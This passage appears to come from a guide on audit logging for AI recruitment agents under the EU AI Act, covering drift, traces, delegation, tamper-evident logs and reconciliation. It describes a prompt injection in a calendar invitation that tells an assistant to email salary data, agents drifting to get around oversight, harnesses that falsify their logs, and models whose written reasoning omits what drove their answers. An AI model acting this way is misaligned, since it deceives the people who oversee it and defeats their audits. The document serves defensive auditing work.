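| HR retrains the model on the latest 12 months of applications | A new model version, perhaps followed by different results for some groups |
| HR changes the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's settings | A settings change, with the old and new values |
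| The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model | A new model version from the supplier |

Each of these events is a reason for the provider to check whether a substantial modification has taken place. The provider does this by comparing the change with what it planned for in the original assessment. For systems that keep learning after sale, Article 43(4) expressly states that changes the provider determined and documented in advance are not substantial modifications.

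Agents can change in more ways than a conventional ranking system. At least four kinds of change need events of their own:

- A model update. The software should record the exact version with every call, since a supplier can change the model behind an unchanged product name.
- A new tool. The log should cover every change to the list of permitted tools, and any attempt to use a tool outside it. Nannini and colleagues warn that an agent that finds new tools while it runs may no longer match the set of tools its provider assessed.
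- An edited prompt. Any change to the agent's standing instructions should create a new recorded version, even if it is one sentence long. Schnurr includes revised prompts that unlock new capabilities among the changes that can alter a system's risks.
- Accumulated memory. If the agent keeps information between tasks, the software should log each addition and save a copy of the memory at regular intervals. An agent that remembers which applicants recruiters liked last month may judge this month's applicants differently, although nobody decided to change it.

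Changes to safeguards and to the organisation around the agent can matter as much. An employer might loosen a content filter, which the software can log, or reduce the number of recruiters who review proposals, which it probably can't. The employer would need to tell the provider about the reduction in reviewers.

A series of minor updates can also together become a substantial modification, and Schnurr suggests that the AI Office consider checking for this periodically. A provider could miss it by comparing each version only with the previous one, so it should keep the version it originally assessed and compare later versions with that.

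An agent's behaviour can also change when a connected system is updated. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate the risk of surgery, and a second system uses that estimate to determine when to raise an alarm after the operation. If an update improves the first system but changes the distribution of its scores, the second may perform worse even though it was not modified. The same could happen to the recruitment agent if the employer replaced the software that extracts text from CVs. The agent's log should therefore record the versions of connected systems where available.

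*Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* reproduces the Commission's list of planned guidance, which includes guidelines on substantial modification. Schnurr wants the guidelines to include examples of changes that do and do not qualify, and to be usable by engineers as well as lawyers.

### Can an agent comply if its drift is untraceable?

An agent's behaviour can also change without an update. Nannini and colleagues accept that an agent may adapt as it works, for instance by choosing among documented tools, provided its provider foresaw, tested and documented the adaptation. They regard learning that alters the model itself after sale as a possible substantial modification. The hardest case is what they call emergent behavioural drift, in which an agent finds new ways to combine its tools, builds up memory that alters its behaviour, or learns to get around oversight.

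Their argument that a high-risk agent with untraceable drift cannot comply runs roughly as follows:

1. The conformity assessment covers a certain range of behaviour.
2. After sale, the provider must be able to show that the agent still meets the requirements.
3. If the provider cannot detect when the agent leaves the assessed range, it cannot show this.
4. The agent therefore fails the requirements on oversight, accuracy, robustness, logging and post-market monitoring, and the provider may not place it on the EU market.

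Nannini and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that these requirements were already binding. The amendment has since postponed them, but their reasoning will apply once the requirements take effect.

Article 72 requires a provider to evaluate continuing compliance whatever caused the system's behaviour to change, so Nannini and colleagues' conclusion doesn't depend on calling drift a substantial modification. A provider could argue that drift is not even a "change to an AI system" if nobody altered the system. Under the Blue Guide's test for software, a company checks whether an update changed the product's functions or performance in a way the first risk assessment did not anticipate, whether the hazard changed or the risk rose, and whether the company then supplied the modified product or put it into service. Nannini and colleagues point out that gradual drift fits this test badly, since there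 may be no update and no new supply.

The meaning of "untraceable" matters more. Article 12 requires only a level of traceability appropriate to the system's purpose, so it doesn't rule out an agent just because its language model can give different answers to the same input and the provider often can't explain why. If it did, it would exclude almost every agent built on a language model. The argument is much stronger if "untraceable" means that the provider can't tell whether the agent's behaviour has changed.

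Nannini and colleagues propose a remedy that fits this narrower meaning, because a provider can carry it out without explaining individual outputs. They recommend regular snapshots of the agent's tools, memory and policies, monitoring for drift from the behaviour measured at the conformity assessment, automatic alerts when that drift passes a set threshold, and a written procedure for deciding whether a change is substantial.

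For example, the recruitment agent normally proposes rejecting 1,400 of 2,000 applicants a month. If the applicants stay similar and each proposal is independent, the number would fall between about 1,360 and 1,440 in 95% of months. A month with 1,500 proposed rejections would need an explanation. Small groups are harder to monitor. Among 100 applicants over 55 with the same expected rejection rate, anything from 61 to 79 proposed rejections would be normal, so the provider may need several months of data to notice a change.

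A high count could also mean that weaker candidates applied that month. To separate the two explanations, the provider can regularly run the agent on a fixed set of test applications. If the test results stay stable while the live rejection rate rises, the applicants have probably changed. If the test results shift too, the agent has probably changed. The test must use a copy of the agent's current memory, or it will miss drift caused by that memory.

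Testing cannot cover everything an agent might do. Nannini and colleagues calculate that an agent with *k* tools and *n* steps has up to *k*ⁿ sequences of tool use. With five tools and 12 steps, that is about 244 million. Schnurr observes that providers can define the original assessment more broadly so that it covers more later changes. But the provider would still have to test and monitor that broader range.

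In practice, the argument mainly limits how providers can design agents. A provider that can't monitor the effects of memory can turn it off between job applications, fix the model version where the supplier allows this, and block any tool that isn't on the approved list. An agent that still changes in ways its provider cannot detect should not screen applicants, and Nannini and colleagues seem right that the Act would not allow it to.

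### An event list for the recruitment agent

Applied to the recruitment agent, the method produces a list like this one:

| Event | What it helps someone find out | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| The employer opens a vacancy in the agent | Whether the employer uses the agent for jobs the provider did not assess | Substantial modification; deployer monitoring |
| The agent reads an application or fails to | Whether it judged applicants on incomplete information | Risk; post-market monitoring |
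| The agent calls the model | Which model version assessed the applicant | Substantial modification; post-market monitoring |
| The agent calls a tool and receives a result | Whether it used data or took actions outside its task | Risk; deployer monitoring |
| The agent proposes to reject or advance an applicant | Whether rejection rates differ between groups or change over time | Risk; post-market monitoring |
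| A recruiter approves, changes or refuses a proposal | How often recruiters disagree with the agent | Deployer monitoring; post-market monitoring |
| The email service accepts or refuses a rejection email | Whether an email went out without approval | Risk; deployer monitoring |
| An error occurs, or the software blocks an action | Whether the agent is failing or someone is trying to manipulate it | Risk; deployer monitoring |
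| Someone changes the prompt, tools, filters or cut-off score | Whether the change was part of the original assessment | Substantial modification |
| The agent adds to memory that lasts between applications | Whether earlier cases could influence later ones | Substantial modification; risk |

The provider could reasonably choose a different list. An agent without lasting memory doesn't need the final entry, and one that interviews applicants would need events for the interview. Whatever the list, every event should have a purpose, and every risk in the register should have at least one event that could reveal it or a written reason why none can.

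### Logging too little and logging too much

An audit trail should record more than errors, because an unfair rejection usually isn't a software error. If 1% of the recruitment agent's 60,000 monthly events were errors, an error-only log would contain 600 events and might hold nothing about most of the 1,400 proposed rejections. Many software teams already log errors and may be tempted to use that log as the audit trail. VDE's summary of ISO/IEC 24970 could encourage this if someone read only the part on what to record, which is largely about error codes, retries and recovery steps.

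The employer can check whether the agent's log omits rejected applicants by picking 20 of them from its own database and looking for them in the log. If most are missing, the employer cannot use the log to review individual cases. It also cannot calculate a rejection rate from the log, because the log lacks the total number of applications.

The provider can also test the list before the agent goes into use. It can stage some of the risks from the register in a test environment, for example by lowering the cut-off score or supplying an unreadable CV. It can then give the log to a colleague who does not know what happened. If the colleague cannot find one of the staged risks in the log, an event is probably missing or contains too little information.

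Logging everything can put too much personal data in the log. If each of the agent's 12 model calls for each applicant stores the full CV, 2,000 applicants a month produce 24,000 copies. Storing each CV once and referring to it from each event would avoid most of the copying. Nannini and colleagues also warn that a log detailed enough to reconstruct an agent's decisions can turn into surveillance that breaches the GDPR's rule on data minimisation, which limits personal data to what the purpose requires.

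The provider can find unnecessary event types by asking the person responsible for each one what it is for and when someone last used it. A type with no purpose may be worth removing. Lack of use alone is weaker evidence, since nobody may need the record of a prompt change until a job candidate complains. If recruiters routinely dismiss warnings without reading them, that also suggests there are too many, and a serious one could easily be missed.

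The provider cannot recover events it never recorded, so when it is unsure about an event type, it is safer to log it and remove it at the next review if it proves unnecessary. In such cases, the provider can often log that something happened without copying the personal data involved. It should review the list of event types whenever the risk register changes and after any incident that did not show up in the log.

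## What the record of one agent run should contain

After choosing which events to log, the provider has to decide what to record about each one. For the recruitment agent, a run covers one application. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out that the Act does not specify a session log for agents. A practical test is whether an outsider could trace a single rejection email back to the information, the version of the agent and the people that led to it.

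### The fields

| Field | Why someone would need it |
|---|---|
| Run identifier | Groups all the events of one application |
| Event identifier | Lets other records refer to this event |
| Parent event | Shows which operation started this one |
| Start and end time | Puts events in order |
| Acting identity | Tells the agent, its sub-agents and the recruiters apart |
| Person or organisation it acts for | Shows whose authority the agent used |
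| Model requested, and exact version that answered | Reveals a change of model |
| Settings, such as temperature | Helps explain why answers vary |
| System prompt version | Reveals a change to the agent's standing instructions |
| Input | Shows what the model had to work with |
| Retrieved documents, with versions | Shows, for example, which job description the agent used |
| Memory read and written | Shows whether earlier applications could have influenced this one |
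| Tool call, with its arguments | Shows what the agent tried to do |
| The tool's actual response | Shows what happened |
| Output | Preserves an answer that may be impossible to reproduce |
| Policy applied, with its version and result | Shows which rule allowed, blocked or paused an action |
| Human decision | Shows who approved, changed or refused a proposal |
| Component that wrote the record | Helps an auditor decide how far to trust it |

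Every event record should include identifiers, times, identities and the component that wrote it. The other fields depend on the type of event, since a temperature setting applies to a model call but not to a recruiter's approval.

The parent field is useful partly because different systems' clocks can be out of sync. If a recruiter approves a rejection at 11:02:40 and the email leaves one second later, an email service whose clock is two seconds behind will timestamp the email 11:02:39, before the approval. The parent field still shows that the approval came first.

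The record should list the retrieved text that the model received. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) makes this a design principle, and its example records the passages that entered the model's context rather than everything the agent could have searched. If the employer's hiring folder holds 200 documents and the agent retrieved three paragraphs, an auditor would learn almost nothing from a record of access to the folder.

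Tool calls need the most care. AAIF recommends recording both what the agent requested and what happened. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which proposes a record format for agents, adds a stage in between for the exact command the software executed. This command can differ from the action the model proposed if, for instance, the software replaces an email address the model supplied with the one in the applicant database.

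### Traces and spans

Software engineers already have a standard way to record connected operations. A span records one operation's start and end times, its identifier and the identifier of its parent span. A trace is the tree of spans that belong to one task. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, defines common trace formats that different monitoring tools can read. Its conventions for generative AI define the field names.

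OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* describes the usual tree of spans. The top span, `invoke_agent`, covers the agent's work. Under it, each model call has a `chat` span and each tool call has an `execute_tool` span. Other spans cover retrieving documents and creating an agent.

Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, an agent span can hold the agent's identifier and version, the temperature, the model requested and the model that responded. Both model names matter because they can differ. In the documentation's example, the software requests "gpt-4" and the answer comes from "gpt-4-0613". A tool span can hold the tool's name, a call identifier, the arguments and the result.

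The most useful fields for an audit are off by default. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* makes system instructions, inputs, outputs, retrieved documents, tool arguments and tool results optional, because they can be large and sensitive. With the default settings, the recruitment agent's trace would show 12 model calls and the duration and number of tokens (word fragments) for each, but not the text that led the agent to propose a rejection. This default suits engineers who monitor speed and cost, but a provider that relies on it for Article 12 may find the log nearly useless when a candidate complains.

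The conventions are also unfinished. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), a post for the software vendor TrueFoundry, reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, which was still marked "Development" and had no official release on 21 August. Greptime (2026), another vendor, lists changes to the AI fields in every release from 1.37 to 1.41. Version 1.37, for example, replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. An auditor who searched several years of logs under one name would miss every event recorded under the other. Each event should therefore include the version of the conventions it follows.

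A trace covers only the operations that software records. Many companies route model calls through a gateway, a server that sits between their applications and the model suppliers. Wang notes that a gateway cannot observe planning, retrieval or tool use that happens inside the application. The recruitment agent's provider would need to record those steps in the agent itself.

### What the conventions leave out

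The attribute list on OpenTelemetry's main site, OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, has no field for several things that the Act's three purposes call for:

- the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts;
- the person the action affects, here the applicant;
- the policy that allowed or blocked an action, and its version;
- the human decision to approve, change or refuse it;
- the version of the system prompt, since there is a field for a prompt's name but none for its version.

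The new repository may fill some of these gaps, and Wang reports that it already covers planning and memory operations. A mid-2026 proposal on OpenTelemetry's project pages would add a field recording whether a security check allowed an action, blocked it, issued a warning or asked a person. The field would show that the software sought approval, but not who gave it. As quoted in *Agentic process evidence*, the AI Security Verification Standard from OWASP, a software security organisation, requires logs of security-critical actions to include the approver's identity, the time, the action's parameters and the outcome. A full approval record should also show what the reviewer saw.

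Other trace formats have gaps similar to OpenTelemetry's. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace agents, found no unified format. Few existing formats cover all five of model steps, tool calls, memory, messages between agents and changes to outside systems.

Until the conventions settle, the provider can add its own fields beside the standard ones. *Traccia* (2026) does this for a loan-approval agent, tracing it with OpenTelemetry and adding a declared risk level, human reviews and incident records. The paper presents compliance with the Act's duties as a side effect of running the application, with no special compliance code. That seems too optimistic, since someone must still decide which risks the events need to reveal.

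### Recording who delegated what

Agents often hand part of a task to other agents. The recruitment agent might use one sub-agent to read CVs and another to write emails. Each can log in to its tools correctly and still leave no record of who authorised the work.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes five layers of authority: the human user, the organisation operating the agent, the main agent, its sub-agents and the tools. Every action should be traceable through these layers to a person, and no layer should pass on more authority than it received. The paper cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agent actions to a human sponsor in all their environments.

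The usual cause is that a tool receives only the identity of the account that called it. Surapani and colleagues examined the documentation for Amazon's Bedrock Agents and found that every call is attributable to the agent's service role, a kind of software account, and that the person the agent is acting for does not appear. If 40 recruiters used an agent set up this way, all the emails it sent for them would come from the same account.

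To preserve the chain, the software should record each handover as an event of its own, with:

- the identity of the party that delegated and the party that received the task;
- the task itself;
- the limits on it, such as permitted operations, data, recipients and expiry time;
- the parent event in the delegating agent's log.

An auditor can then start at a tool call and follow the handovers upwards. PROV-DM, a vocabulary from the web standards body W3C for describing the history of data, represents each link with the relation `actedOnBehalfOf`. The auditor can also compare the limits at each step. If the main agent could only read files but its sub-agent sent an email, authority has expanded somewhere in the chain. Surapani and colleagues recommend recording the chain as it stood at each call, because permissions can change or expire during a long task.

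In recruitment, the chain leads back to a standing decision, such as a recruiter opening a vacancy and switching on screening, because nobody instructs the agent to assess each application. The record should refer to that decision. If the employer set up screening centrally, the chain may end with the organisation, although it helps to name the role responsible.

The record must also show where the agent's information came from, because a chain of authority doesn't explain why the agent acted. Surapani and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings. One invitation contains an instruction to send salary information to an outside address. The assistant tries to look up the salary and send the email, and the software refuses both. The record of the refusal includes the matching rule and the untrusted invitation that influenced the request.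 If the record left out the invitation, an investigator would see only an assistant trying to leak salary data for no apparent reason. A CV with hidden instructions to the model could cause a similar problem in hiring.

Digital signatures can strengthen the chain, and *Agent Flight Recorder* recommends a signed delegation when a task crosses from one organisation to another. But a signature shows only that the holder of a key authorised something, not that they understood or intended the particular action that followed. Surapani and colleagues regard this gap as unsolved. For example, a recruiter who opens a vacancy authorises screening in general, and only a separate decision shows that the recruiter agreed to reject a particular applicant.

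### One application as a trace

An abridged trace of one application could look like this, with 10 of its 30 events:

| Event | Parent | Time | Who or what acted | What the record contains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 09:14:02 | Recruitment agent 3.2, for recruiter R-17 | Start of the run for application A-1187; authority from R-17's opening of vacancy V-88 |
| 2 | 1 | 09:14:02 | Recruitment agent | Handover of the CV to the document sub-agent, limited to reading this file |
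| 3 | 2 | 09:14:03 | Document sub-agent 1.4 | Call to the text extractor; response: text from 2 of 4 pages, with a warning |
| 4 | 1 | 09:14:05 | Recruitment agent | Retrieval of job description, version 5; no memory read |
| 5 | 1 | 09:14:06 | Recruitment agent | Model call with exact model version, settings, system prompt 14 and the results of events 3 and 4; output: three years of relevant experience |
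| 6 | 1 | 09:14:21 | Recruitment agent | Proposal to reject, based on event 5, because the job requires five years |
| 7 | 6 | 09:14:21 | Policy software | Rule 7, version 2: rejections need approval; action paused |
| 8 | 7 | 11:02:40 | Recruiter R-17 | Approval of the rejection |
| 9 | 8 | 11:02:41 | Recruitment agent | Call to the email tool with template 4 and the applicant's address; response: accepted for delivery |
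| 10 | 1 | 11:02:43 | Recruitment agent | Final output: "candidate informed" |

Suppose the applicant complains that she has eight years of experience. An investigator starts with the email in event 9 and follows the parent field back through the approval and the policy check to the proposal in event 6. The parent of event 6 is the start of the run, which doesn't explain the proposal, so the investigator follows the reference to event 5 and from there to event 3, where the extractor read only half of her CV. The model may have correctly assessed the text it received, but the extraction was incomplete and the agent continued despite the warning.

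This is why the proposal needs to list the events it relied on as well as its parent. The default OpenTelemetry settings would also have hidden the extractor's warning, because they leave out tool results. Since the extractor didn't return an error, the trace would have recorded event 3 as an ordinary successful call.

Almost two hours pass between events 7 and 8. Many tracing tools are designed for tasks that finish in seconds or minutes, so they may start a new trace when the recruiter responds. The run identifier must stay the same after the pause, or the email will be in a different trace from the proposal that led to it. The provider should test this before relying on the log.

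### How much to store

Storage is cheap at this scale. At 4 kB per event, or roughly 600 words of text, 30 events for each of 2,000 applications take up 240 MB a month. Saving the full prompt for all 12 model calls, at 100 kB each, would add 1.2 MB per application, or 2.4 GB a month. Six months of both would take about 16 GB, which fits on an inexpensive memory card.

Full capture is still wasteful, because the system prompt, the job description and the CV may each appear in all 12 prompts. The provider can instead store each of them once, with a version number, and refer to that version from the events. OpenTelemetry recommends storing content separately in production when it is sensitive or when volume is a concern, partly because the provider can then restrict access to the content more tightly than to the trace. It has not yet defined a common way to record the references, so each provider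 has to design its own.

A third option is sampling, which keeps only some of the runs. The table compares the three and assumes, for the second row, that each application contains 100 kB of text that is not shared with others:

| Method | Storage a month | What an investigator can recover |
|---|---|---|
| Full capture | 2.64 GB | Everything the model received, with much repetition |
| References to versioned content | About 440 MB | The same, as long as nobody has deleted or overwritten the content |
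| Full capture of a 10% sample | 264 MB | Everything for about 200 applications and nothing for the other 1,800 |

An audit trail should not be sampled, although sampling works well for measuring response times. With a 10% sample, about 1,260 of the 1,400 proposed rejections each month would have no record to check if the applicant complained. Engineers commonly sample traces to save money, so the provider should check that sampling is off for the audit trail. OpenTelemetry's guidance also allows software to upload the text of a prompt even when it discards the trace, which could leave the provider with a prompt but no record of the run it came from.

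References seem the best choice for the recruitment agent, but they require strict version control, so that "system prompt 14" always means the same text. If someone corrects a typo in version 14 instead of creating version 15, every earlier record that refers to version 14 becomes slightly false. A hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the content, can reveal such a change.

### Why a complete record may not be enough to replay a run

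An investigator who reruns the application may get a different result, even if the record contains every field. Language models normally choose among likely words partly at random. Some suppliers accept a seed, a number that fixes the random choices, but OpenTelemetry says only that requests with the same seed are "more likely" to return the same result. Setting the temperature to zero removes most of the deliberate randomness, but small rounding differences on the supplier's computers can still change an answer. The provider should therefore save the original output.

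Replaying a run is still a useful experiment. If the agent proposes rejecting the applicant in 19 of 20 repeats, the original proposal was probably typical of that version of the agent. If it does so in only 11, the outcome was close to a coin toss, which both the employer and the applicant would want to know.

The rules around the model are easier to replay. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) proposes policy checks that always give the same result for the same recorded steps, so anyone with the log and the right version of the policy can reproduce the decision. In the example, an investigator could confirm that rule 7 required approval, even if the model gave a different estimate of the applicant's experience.

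The recorded model version may not reveal every change to a hosted model, because the provider relies on the supplier to report it accurately. The supplier might change a filter or the software that runs the model without changing the version name. The test applications that the provider uses to detect drift can catch some of these changes. OpenTelemetry warns that the recorded supplier may not be the actual one when the agent reaches a model through an intermediary. Once a supplier retires a version, nobody outside that supplier can replay it.

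The agent's own account of a run may also be wrong. In the trace above, the agent's final output is "candidate informed", but the email service confirmed only that it had accepted the message, which could still bounce. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* describes a way to measure such differences. While an agent investigates a database failure and writes its own record, three separate programs capture its tool traffic, commands and file changes. Another program then compares the agent's record with the captured data and calculates a fidelity score, which the agent cannot write itself.

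Approval records deserve the same suspicion. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) observes that agents often record their own approvals, and argues that a checkable claim must specify who writes the records that would settle it. For the recruitment agent, the approval screen should write the record of the recruiter's decision. Suppose the employer claims that no rejection email went out in March without approval. One authenticated email without an approval disproves this, even if other records are missing. If some delivery records are missing and the rest look fine, the claim is undecided.

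### Whether to log the model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text may not be the actual explanation for a decision. Designers of agent records disagree about whether to keep it. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* stores reasoning with each step. *Agent Flight Recorder* leaves reasoning out because its form varies between suppliers and model versions, it raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and suppliers may forbid customers to log it. Some suppliers also provide only a summary.

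A more basic objection is that the text may not reveal what determined the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint about the answer in the prompt. In cases where the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Both models are now old, and the figures may differ for current ones, but there is no good reason to assume that the problem has disappeared.

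If the recruitment agent's written reasoning counts an applicant's age against her, the employer has strong grounds to investigate. Given the finding, though, the absence of any mention of age is only weak evidence that age played no part. At the 25% rate, searching the reasoning for mentions of age would find about 25 of every 100 rejections that age had influenced.

A better test is to change the suspected factor and run the case again. For example, the investigator can move the graduation date in a copy of the CV by 20 years, change nothing else, and compare the results over many repeats. This requires the saved input, prompt version and settings, but not the reasoning.

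On balance, it makes sense to log the model's reasoning where the supplier's terms and data protection law allow it, because it can point investigators to problems they would not otherwise look for. The record should keep it in its own field, labelled as model-generated and marked as complete or summarised. The employer should not record it as the reasons for a decision or send it to a rejected applicant as the explanation. To explain a decision, the employer should rely on the documents the agent used, the criteria it applied and the reasons the recruiter gave for approving the rejection.

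## Protecting, keeping and deleting the logs

The Act does not require logs to be tamper-evident, meaning that an auditor can detect later changes even if nothing prevents them. In the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, Articles 12 and 19 do not mention hashes, signatures or alteration. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist unauthorised outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance, but this does not cover a provider that edits its own records.

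Product descriptions can give the mistaken impression that the AI Act requires hash-chained logs. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026), which describes a memory system for agents, presents a hash-chained log and an AI Act checklist under one heading, although it adds that the checklist is not a conformity assessment. A draft internet standard on agent identity states that audit records "MUST be tamper-evident", but *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* points out that the draft creates no legal duty. A buyer who is told that Article 12 requires a hash chain or a blockchain can ask the vendor to cite the relevant paragraph.

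There are still good reasons to build one. The recruitment agent's provider holds the log that would show whether its own product treated an applicant unfairly. If the provider could edit that log without leaving a trace, the applicant's lawyer would have reason to doubt every entry. AESIA also recommends protecting records against unwanted changes, loss and unauthorised access, and recording who opens them, when, from where and with what permissions.

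### Recording outside the agent's own process

The provider first has to decide which program writes the log. An agent usually runs inside a harness, the software that calls tools for the model, and the harness usually writes the log too. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the harness. Three kept an append-only log, but the harness wrote it.

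Events can go missing this way without any dishonesty. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sent several in one reply, the harness rejected the reply without recording it or the rejection. In one set of tests, this fault, or a similar one involving rejected arguments, affected 19 of SWE-agent's 28 runs, and the records still looked complete.

A separate program should therefore do the recording. Any harness has to call the model and outside tools, and the program can record those calls as they happen. For the recruitment agent, the provider could put one gateway in front of the model and another in front of the email service and the applicant database. Both gateways should run under accounts that the agent cannot use. The provider should also block every other network route, as Dai and colleagues did in their strictest test, or the agent could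 bypass the gateways.

The gateways should write to append-only storage, which accepts new entries but prevents anyone from changing or deleting old ones before a set date. An administrator with enough privileges may still be able to bypass this, so changes to the log must also be detectable.

### Hash chains, signatures and checkpoints

The usual hash function, SHA-256, turns any content into a 32-byte fingerprint, and changing one letter produces a completely different one. In a hash chain, each entry's hash also covers the hash of the entry before it:

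*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *r*ᵢ)

Here *r*ᵢ is the new record, *h*ᵢ₋₁ is the previous entry's hash, ‖ means joining the two, and *H* is the hash function. If someone changes a recruiter's refusal to an approval in entry 500, that entry's hash no longer matches its content. If the person recalculates the hash, entry 501 no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log.

A hash chain alone cannot reveal an edit to its last entry, because no later hash depends on that entry. *Agent Flight Recorder* reports a test of ten edits, each at a different position in a log of 10,000 events. The hash chain revealed every edit except the one to the final event. Someone who controls the whole log can also change an entry and recalculate every hash, producing a new chain with no errors.

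Digital signatures make it harder for an intruder to alter the log undetected. The recorder signs entries with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check them. But the provider normally holds the private key, so it can rewrite the log and sign it again.

The remedy is to lodge a checkpoint, a short summary of the log at a certain time, with someone outside the company. A Merkle tree is a convenient way to calculate the summary:

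1. The software hashes every event.
2. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair.
3. It repeats this until a single hash, the root, remains.
4. It sends the root to the outsider, who stores it with the date.

Changing any event changes the root. To prove that the log contained a particular event, the provider supplies that event and the neighbouring hash at each level, and the auditor recalculates the root. The recruitment agent's 60,000 monthly events need 16 levels, because 2¹⁶ (65,536) is the smallest power of two that covers them. The proof takes about 16 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 512 bytes. A lawyer could check the record of a client's rejection without seeing any other applicant's data.

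The checkpoints' value as evidence depends on which outsider holds them. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) warns that an append-only log run within the operator's trust domain still requires everyone to trust the operator. A second server in the provider's data centre is therefore not enough. The employer could hold the checkpoints, which would work well in a dispute with the provider but less well if an applicant accused both of them.

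*Agent Flight Recorder* argues for a public blockchain when the parties have not agreed on a neutral intermediary in advance. Only the root goes on the blockchain. With a checkpoint every 100 events, the recruitment agent would need 600 checkpoints a month. At the paper's assumed prices, these would cost about $1.40 on a low-cost secondary network and about $4,100 on the main Ethereum network.

A rejected applicant has not agreed on an intermediary, but EU law offers a simpler solution. Under the eIDAS regulation on electronic identification and trust services, a qualified timestamp from an approved provider carries a presumption of integrity. *Mandato* (2026) proposes using these timestamps for agent logs, and they seem preferable to a blockchain for a recruitment agent in the EU.

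A checkpoint protects only the events logged before it. The recruitment agent produces about 83 events an hour on average, so with hourly checkpoints an intruder could rewrite roughly that many without contradicting a checkpoint. A provider could also delay a checkpoint deliberately, so the outsider should notice when one fails to arrive and ask why.

### What it costs

*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes PunkGo, a recorder that stores agent actions in a Merkle tree. On a desktop computer, it took a median of 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds per action and handled about 400 actions a second. At that speed, a month of the recruitment agent's actions would take two and a half minutes to record. With 10,000 entries, a proof contained 14 hashes, or 448 bytes.

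The prototype would need work before it could handle a full month of events in one tree. It loads every stored hash each time it adds an entry, so it slows down as the log grows, and Zhang found a test with 100,000 entries impractical. Starting a new tree every day, with about 2,000 events in each, would avoid the problem.

Two of PunkGo's design choices would suit the recruitment agent badly. It does not log actions it refuses for lack of permission, although those are among the events most likely to show a risk. It also relies on everyone with full control of the computer being honest, and a provider has that control over its own servers.

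*Agent Flight Recorder* measured a median overhead of about 48 microseconds per event, with occasional delays of about 30 milliseconds when the software prepared a checkpoint. Each event took 512 bytes, compared with 272 in a plain log. At 512 bytes per event, the recruitment agent would produce about 31 MB of logs a month. The main test used artificial events, but the overhead is so small next to a model call that it is a poor reason not to protect a log.

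### What a valid chain does not prove

A hash chain shows that nobody has changed an entry since the software wrote it, but not that the entry was true or that the log is complete. Dai and colleagues tested this by making a harness with a hash chain falsify its own record while running. The harness left out the model's reply in 14 runs and added a sentence the model had never produced in another 14, and the chain verified in all 28.

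*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* proves the point about completeness more generally. Suppose an agent sent only approved emails in March. If it had also sent an unapproved one and left it out of the log, the log would be identical, so no check that reads only the log can distinguish the two cases, however many hashes and signatures the log contains. An auditor with the log, its checkpoints and public keys can verify only that no recorded entry is missing, so *Mandato* goes too far in stating that this auditor can verify completeness without trusting the operator.

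Careful reading is also an unreliable way to detect altered records. Dai and colleagues altered one place in each of 115 records and showed each record to three people. By majority, the readers identified 37% of the altered records and wrongly flagged 10% of the unaltered ones. One AI model identified 85% of the altered records but wrongly flagged 42% of the unaltered ones.

### Finding the gaps

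Sequence numbers can reveal missing entries if requests are numbered before they are logged. Suppose the email gateway numbers each request as it arrives. If the log contains requests 1,261 and 1,263 but not 1,262, an entry is missing. If the logging software instead assigned a number as it wrote each entry, a request lost before then would never get a number and the sequence would look complete. The system in *aiAuthZ* (2026) reports gaps separately from broken hashes, which helps an investigator tell a missing entry from an altered one.

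The stronger check is reconciliation, which compares the agent's log with a record that someone else wrote. It should look for actions missing from the log, and also for logged actions that are missing from the other record and may never have happened.

Suppose the recruitment agent's log shows 1,260 rejection emails in March and the email service's delivery record shows 1,263. The agent may have sent the three extra emails by a route the log does not cover, the log may have lost their entries, or a recruiter may have used the same account. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* describes a similar case, in which a correctly signed log lists three emails and the mail gateway lists four. Because people share the account with the agent, the records do not show who sent the fourth. Giving the agent an email account that nobody else uses would remove that doubt.

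The model supplier's records can serve the same purpose. As a quick first check, the provider can see whether the supplier's usage record also shows about 24,000 calls for the month. The totals can match even if one call is missing and another was invented, so the provider should then compare the call identifiers. Dai and colleagues retrieved a supplier's stored copies of 708 model calls and found them identical to their own outside record.

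Their results suggest that reconciliation works well. When the team fixed the rules before the runs, the comparison found 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. In an earlier set, before the team added more exceptions to its rules, the comparison flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records, mostly because the last tool result of a run never goes back to the model. A provider will probably need to spend some time on such exceptions.

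Reconciliation has to cover the tools as well as the model. In one test, a harness changed a failed result to a pass before the model received it, so a record of the model's traffic contained the same false result. The operating system's record of the failed process revealed the change in all 11 cases. If a harness hid the CV extractor's warnings from both the model and the log, only a record taken at the extractor would show them. An action that leaves no second record can still escape detection.

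### How long to keep the logs

Articles 19 and 26(6) set a minimum retention period of six months. The period chosen must also suit the system's purpose, so some systems may need a longer one, and other EU or national law can set a different period.

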